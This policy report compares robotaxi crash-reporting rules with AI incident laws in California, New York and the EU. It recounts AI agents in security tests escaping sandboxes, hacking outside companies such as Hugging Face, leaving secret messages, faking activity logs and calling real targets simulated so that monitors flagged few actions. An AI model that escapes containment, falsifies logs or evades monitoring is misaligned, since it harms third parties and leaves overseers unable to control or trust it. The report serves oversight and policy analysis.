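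The report pointed to fields that already do this, including transport, vaccines and cybersecurity. Its transport examples were aircraft incident reports to the NTSB, NHTSA's portal for vehicle defects, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential reports for the aviation regulator. Aviation seems to have influenced the advice more than cars did. Bommasani and colleagues noted that people who report aviation problems get limited immunity from enforcement, and that such incentives can help because compliance may be poor even when reporting is mandatory.

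One proposal would require developers to report, let users report voluntarily, and pass the reports to agencies with the authority to act. It would start with a narrow set of harms that agencies could widen later, because broad criteria can make the important reports hard to find. NHTSA instead started with a broad definition of a robotaxi crash.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. Legislators had narrowed it by then. They limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. These changes followed the advice to start narrow, but legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, which made the law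 harder to widen later.

### Critical safety incidents in California

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

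- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

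A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

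A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it and whether the company was using the model internally. NHTSA requests much more after a crash, so a company like Cruise could more easily leave out an important fact under SB 53. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas NHTSA requires some updates. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

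The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this clause.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, although contractors can be the first to know about a failure, as they were at Cruise.

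### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

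The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

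A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. There were no reported injuries and no sign of $1 billion in damage, so the only category that might apply was deception of the developer. Later that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation finding that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like an attempt to evade monitoring.

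SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't seem to cover it, although KQED reported that it does. OpenAI could more easily argue that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure such an increase, and the developer makes the first judgement. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about a similar weakness in an earlier New York AI rule, which let companies decide whether they were covered and with which few complied.

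Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, but in this case the company's own models carried out the attack. The law also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems, or an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

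The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but limited them to an 18-day period. They also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. The NTSB, by contrast, sets the scope of its own crash investigations. California's Attorney General has since opened an inquiry that could go further than METR and Redwood's.

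According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent. Contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES.

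No company is publicly known to have reported a critical safety incident by early December 2026. Cal OES must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027. In August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

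### New York asks for faster reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The final version uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same four pieces of information about an incident as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

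New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write and enforce rules as broad, so the department might be able to clarify a vague duty without waiting for legislators.

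The law firm Davis Polk says the state's Attorney General can also enforce parts of the law against large developers. Braidwood, who runs the technology company GLACIS, says the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting.

### Two duties in the European Union

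The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate reporting duties for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Both duties cover "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

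If a user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, that single death might be enough to require the company to file a report in the EU, but probably not in California unless the company had lost control of the model. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that even the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

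Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 will cover few systems for another year.

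Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses one if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

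The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The cybersecurity category fits the attack on Hugging Face better than anything in SB 53.

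Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU does not have to combine the reports made under the two articles or share them with the public. No report under either article appears to have become public by early December, but that is little evidence of how many companies have filed.

### The rules side by side

| | Robotaxi crash-reporting order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and code |
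|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 2021 | Yes, since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 under May 2026 deal | Yes, since August 2025 |
| What counts | Crash with the system engaged shortly before or during it | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception | Largely as in California | Death or other serious harm | Same harms; code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
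| Who reports | Companies named by NHTSA | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | NHTSA | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | National authorities | AI Office |
| Deadline | Five days, or monthly for minor ADS crashes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
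| What is published | Most of each report | Yearly anonymised summary | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
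| Near misses | No | Only some deception | Largely as in California | No | Some cybersecurity breaches |
| Exposure data in reports | No | No | No | No | No |
| Can the recipient order a fix? | Yes, through a recall | No | Can write and enforce rules | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |

Under SB 53, property damage alone becomes catastrophic at $1 billion, a million times NHTSA's $1,000 threshold for robotaxi crashes. NHTSA receives enough crash reports to look for patterns, but Cal OES may receive too few to do the same, and those it does receive may arrive after a disaster.

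The robotaxi order and the AI laws do little about near misses. But the order does cover minor crashes, so a robotaxi that scrapes a post gives NHTSA some warning of a fault that could later injure someone. SB 53 normally has no equivalent category for a model that escapes a sandbox without hurting anyone. California does require large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries could warn the state before an incident, though the developer decides what to assess and how.

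The public also sees much less of an AI incident report than of a crash report. NHTSA lets companies hide three fields, whereas SB 53 exempts the whole report from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a stronger reason to withhold a description of how a model got past its safeguards than to withhold an account of a car hitting a fence. Cal OES may also have to keep its summaries vague, because so few companies train frontier models that details could easily reveal which one had the incident.

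None of the reports has to include how much people used the system. Robotaxi mileage is at least partly available from other sources, but there would be no comparable usage figure to turn a yearly total from Cal OES into a rate.

Cal OES can review a report and pass it to other agencies, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer repair a model or take it offline. In the EU, national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system, and the Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models. In this respect, the EU rules are the closest to robotaxi regulation.

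### What voluntary databases can know

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on news reports, as the AI Incident Database does. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a machine-learning model to find and summarise them. Both databases cover far more kinds of harm than SB 53 does, and their entries often contain enough detail to explain what happened. For example, they can include the attack on Hugging Face, which California's official summary will probably omit.

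Incident databases can also show the minimum number of people harmed. But they miss most incidents, and they capture sudden, dramatic events reported in English more often than slow or widespread harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on the reporting rate, exposure and the rate of harm. If *E* is the amount of use, *r* the harm per use and *p* the share of incidents that get into the database, the recorded count is *N* = *p* × *r* × *E*.

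Suppose recorded incidents double in a year while use triples. If *p*, the share of incidents recorded, stayed the same, harm per use fell by a third, even though the problem looks worse in the database. If instead *p* doubled because journalists became twice as likely to cover each incident, harm per use fell by two thirds. A trend can therefore be informative even when the database misses most incidents, as long as it misses about the same share each year.

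Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some of the 2025 entries described large groups of users, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, an increase of at least 5,000-fold. The two increases differ mostly because of what each entry happened to describe, and neither is a good measure of how much more dangerous chatbots became.

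The researchers recommend using several sources to estimate use and harm separately, and giving no estimate when the plausible range is too wide. They rank direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings, as the best evidence. California's autonomous vehicles are covered by both mandatory reports and the news-based database, but monthly counts from the database barely tracked those from the reports. Most other AI systems have no mandatory reports to check news-based counts against.

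## Whether the robotaxi model fits other AI systems

Legislators could give other AI systems the mandatory reports they lack by copying the rules for robotaxis. The argument from precedent rests on six premises about robotaxis:

1. Their failures are discrete events that people can see.
2. The operator learns of them.
3. The operator can measure exposure.
4. An agency already has the power to demand reports and remedies.
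5. The operator can install a fix, and others can check whether it worked.
6. Someone identifiable answers for the system.

If other AI systems share these features, similar rules should work for them. Some of the rules may still suit a system that lacks one feature. For example, an agency can collect useful reports about a product it can't recall, but a reporting rule is of little use if nobody notices the failures.

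### Discrete, visible failures

A robotaxi crash has a time, a place and usually some damage. Robotaxis can also fail without hitting anything, as when they blocked ambulances during San Francisco's power cut. Some failures of other AI systems are as distinct as a crash, such as when a coding agent deletes a company's files.

Unlike a crash, some AI harm builds up gradually. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need international attention to ten cases. The procedure worked reliably for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but it flagged gradual psychological harm only after grouping many minor interactions. California's SB 53 has no provision for such grouping.

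Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition", because it continues at a low level across a large population and has no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused any of this. But if ChatGPT made some of these people worse, a rule triggered only by a distinct event like a crash would probably miss the harm.

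Their solution comes from banking. Banks track their normal losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. OpenAI's figures imply about 700 million weekly users. If a regulator set the tolerance at 0.08%, OpenAI would have to report once roughly 70,000 more people a week showed these signs. This would create a reportable event where there was none. But the rate could also change because OpenAI had changed how it detects distress, and a tolerance based on the current rate treats that rate as acceptable.

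### Whether the operator finds out

Robotaxi operators normally monitor all their crashes, and the other driver or a passer-by may also report one. Developers of other AI systems can have complete records of a failure without knowing it happened.

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The earliest intrusion was in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

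Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. In its September assessment, Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious.

A harder problem is that an AI system can produce misleading evidence about itself. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the tool flagged about half of the actions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that monitoring tools should be protected as critical security infrastructure.

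The search is still encouraging because it shows that a large developer can go through its records when it decides to. But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion of its own. A duty to monitor, like the one Consumer Reports wants for carmakers, would have given Anthropic a reason to look sooner. Such a duty is harder to justify for private conversations, which users may not want anyone to search.

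### Measuring exposure

Waymo publishes its mileage, but Tesla still has not published its robotaxi mileage. An AI company can count its users, conversations or tasks at least as easily as a robotaxi company counts miles, but choosing which of these counts to use is difficult.

Anthropic's intrusion rate depends heavily on the denominator. In its first search, six of 141,006 test runs led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Counting the fourth incident, seven of the 481 million transcripts contained one, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although it describes almost the same events. The first is more informative because it covers only security tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Similarly, counting a robotaxi's encounters with stopped school buses is more informative than counting its miles.

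Most other AI systems also lack a human benchmark. For example, nobody knows how often human security testers would attack the wrong company if given the same misleading instructions. A regulator could still compare successive versions of a system, and a fall in the rate of harm per opportunity would be useful evidence.

### Power to demand reports and remedies

NHTSA could order companies to report robotaxi crashes because existing law treated driving software as vehicle equipment. American regulators had no equivalent power when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no current policy on frontier models would have required the companies to report the attack, even to the government. Toner is a former OpenAI board member who now directs a policy centre at Georgetown University.

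Arnold and Llerena (2026) were slightly more cautious in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluding that the state laws arguably did not apply. They also found a circularity in those laws, because deciding whether an incident counts as dangerous deception usually takes the kind of information that a report is supposed to provide.

In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. A company can decline a senator's request, but it faces daily fines if it ignores NHTSA's questions. Members of Congress have proposed bills, not yet enacted, that would let federal authorities halt AI models and require independent security audits of the most powerful ones, according to Representative Lieu's office.

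Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators may be able to deal with some reported risks without new AI-specific powers. This is plausible for AI in a medical device or a bank. It helps less when an unreleased model attacks another company from inside a laboratory, because no American safety agency supervises that work.

### Fixes that others can check

Waymo can update its whole fleet within days, but its cars kept passing school buses after one update and kept entering closed freeway lanes after another update. An AI company that runs its models on its own servers can act faster. Anthropic, for example, stopped its security tests on the day it found signs of the problem. By the end of August it had installed software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

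Checking whether a model's behaviour has improved is harder. Anthropic built a simulation based on the worst incident, and the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 82% of the runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. But whenever the newer models did harm, their output had first correctly described the surroundings as fake, so the simulation can't show how they would behave towards a real company. Waymo has less of this difficulty when it tests with a staged school bus, because its software should treat the bus like any other.

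Outsiders can check some fixes without knowing how a model will behave. An engineer can test whether a sealed environment has an internet connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Similarly, the California DMV can confirm that Waymo's cars are staying off the freeways much more easily than that they now handle traffic cones correctly. A regulator could require restrictions like these first, while the company works on the system's behaviour.

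### Someone who answers for the system

Waymo is the obvious company to hold responsible for its robotaxis. Responsibility for other AI systems is often more divided. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when one of Meta's models hacked a third party.

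The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the problem lay more in the supply chain for testing than in four separate model failures. Anthropic, however, judged that the open connection was the immediate cause but that the models also behaved recklessly once they had it.

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is good practice, but it doesn't settle who would pay if a victim sued. For self-driving cars, Britain names a responsible company in advance. The same approach could work here, because a developer knows who is testing its models, but it would not help once a developer has given a model away.

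### Three hard cases

The table applies the six premises to three kinds of AI failure that differ from a crash in different ways.

| Premise | Chatbot harm over months | Open-weight model run by strangers | Agents in security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, visible failure | Rarely, before a crisis | Sometimes | Yes, but victims may not notice |
| Operator learns of it | Has the conversations, may not recognise harm | Developer often doesn't | Sometimes months later |
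| Measurable exposure | Yes, by the company | No | Yes, by the company |
| Agency with power over reports and remedies | Stronger in the EU than in the US | Little power over existing copies | Stronger in the EU than in the US |
| Fix that others can check | Easy to install, hard to check | Can't reach every copy | Isolation yes, behaviour only partly |
| Someone answers | Developer | Whoever runs it, if anyone can find them | Developer and testing company |

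#### A chatbot and months of private conversation

In September 2025 Matthew Raine told a US Senate panel that ChatGPT had "groomed" his 16-year-old son, Adam, to take his own life. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot isolated Adam and encouraged harmful ideas. The alleged harm developed over many conversations.

NHTSA's definition of notice includes unverified allegations, so a similar rule for chatbots would put a death like Adam's on record while the facts were still in dispute. It would also produce reports about deaths unrelated to the chatbot, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who die by suicide.

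The rule's greater weakness is that the report would arrive after the death. Monitoring against a tolerance might show earlier that a new version was making conversations about self-harm worse, though it couldn't identify who was in danger.

Even a prompt investigation might find that records of how an incident began had been deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Keeping everything for longer would help investigators but would expose a lot of private material. Ezell and colleagues suggest extending the retention period where harm is more likely or could be more severe.

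#### An open-weight model run by strangers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, change and run the model. The developer usually can't see what people do with their copies, count how often they use them or install an update. Recalling such a model would be like recalling a car when the manufacturer has no list of owners and some owners have rebuilt the engine.

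Even identifying the AI model involved can be difficult. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Neither the operator nor the underlying model had been identified, so it was unclear who could have filed a report or which company, if any, could have fixed the fault.

Regulators could put duties on those they can find, such as businesses that offer an open-weight model to customers, and could take reports from victims. Neither measure would reach a careful criminal running the model on a private computer. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so any safety check has to come before release, when there is the least evidence of how people will use it.

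Banning open-weight models would also take tools from defenders. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* mentions reports that Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model, run on its own equipment, to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

#### AI agents in outside companies' systems

The security tests fit the robotaxi model much better. Each intrusion was a distinct event with a known developer and detailed records. In Anthropic's four cases, the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access. Some models treated clear signs of the real internet as part of the exercise, while one stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

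Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August and promised a full retrospective. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The table lists the dates for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the date of OpenAI's intrusion comes from Platformer, which quoted Reuters.

| Developer | Intrusion | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure |
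|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August or early September | Early September |

If Anthropic had been subject to a five-day reporting rule like NHTSA's, its first report would have been due on 29 July, one day before it publicly disclosed the three incidents, so the deadline itself would have made almost no difference in these cases.

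The reporting duty would have made more difference to who received the information. Anthropic and OpenAI made their disclosures voluntarily, and another developer might have said nothing. An agency that received OpenAI's report could have ordered every large developer to check its tests. It could also have warned Irregular's other clients as soon as Anthropic reported a problem.

A duty to monitor would probably have made the most difference. If Anthropic had discovered the January intrusion within days, it could have checked Irregular's other tests for open connections before the April incidents. That might have prevented all three later incidents, provided the company checked more than the test that failed.

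Fast reports can also get the cause wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement about six weeks later, after its researchers re-ran the worst incident with stronger hints that the internet was real and Mythos 5 mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. A report can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly blame a model's aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone doesn't prove that a model has bad aims, and that closer study has often found a harmless explanation.

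Arnold and Llerena would therefore let companies send a simple notice first when a full report would interfere with containing the damage. A five-day rule could work similarly if the first report covered only facts such as dates, victims and the model's version, and a later update covered the cause.

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents.

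### What a useful report would contain

Ezell and colleagues propose a much fuller incident report for AI agents than SB 53 requires. They sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how it handles information or chooses an action. They use "cognitive errors" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming the agent thinks like a person.

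Similar accidents can have different causes. In one example, two crashes of the same autonomous vehicle caused similar injuries, but one involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database that records both as collisions would hide the difference. The table shows the proposed contents of a report and the information companies would have to keep for investigators.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
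|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, without private details | All inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
| System configuration | Exact version, basic settings and a link to public documentation | Training details and changes between versions |
| Tool access | Which tools the agent had and what they let it do | What it did with each tool, how it got access and any errors |

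Anthropic's worst incident shows why all three are useful. Information about tool access would have revealed the open connection. The logs contained the model's weak reasons for deciding that the internet was fake. Only a record of changes to the system could show that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some of the exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries. The company had worried that those exercises made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause.

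The reasoning a model writes in its logs doesn't always match what drives its actions, so Ezell and colleagues want investigators to be able to re-run serious incidents on the same version of the model. This access goes well beyond what NHTSA's crash form requires and would raise stronger objections about trade secrets.

### Is the robotaxi a poor model?

The precedent may be weak even where other AI systems resemble robotaxis. Koopman argues that Waymo's quick fixes have repeatedly failed, and Consumer Reports objects to gaps in NHTSA's order. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, while Waymo's fleet was growing. These points suggest that regulators might be copying a system that weakens as the industry grows.

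NHTSA did relax its reporting rules, but it still required companies to report every death and serious injury. Waymo's failed fixes are a stronger objection to the robotaxi model, though mainly to relying on recalls. Outsiders know those fixes failed because Waymo had to describe its remedies publicly and Austin had cameras on its school buses. They have much less evidence with which to check Anthropic's account of its own fixes.

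#### Aviation

Aviation handles near misses better. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, while no binding AI rules require companies to report them. An agency investigating AI near misses would have many cases to examine. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some involved escapes from test environments. Investigating these incidents might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given an agency a reason to ask how well developers were containing their agents.

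Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* reports that Arnold and Llerena want a federal AI investigator, modelled on the NTSB, that can compel documents and testimony. They point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after an accident. The NTSB already investigates robotaxis as well as aircraft, so their proposal would extend the robotaxi arrangement more than replace it.

Toner looks to industries where the work is dangerous before any product reaches the public. Banks have government examiners in their offices, and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens must meet set levels of protection. Toner suggests testing AI companies' best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. The robotaxi rules offer little guidance on testing before release, because a car can hit a stranger only once it is on a public road, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside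 a private test.

#### Medicine and public health

Drug safety reporting seems to fit chatbots better than the robotaxi model does. Bommasani and colleagues called their proposal "adverse event reporting", a term used in drug safety. Doctors can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Researchers then check whether the problem is more common among people who took the drug than among similar people who didn't. They could make the same comparison for a chatbot's users, because one person's conversations will rarely show what caused that person's breakdown.

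Public health officials can also act before harm spreads. Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model the same way. SB 53 doesn't require a report of either until someone dies or is injured.

But drug regulators usually have pre-approval trial results, and doctors who see patients may recognise a side effect. A chatbot may reach millions of people without a comparable trial, and when a conversation goes wrong, no one but the user may see it.
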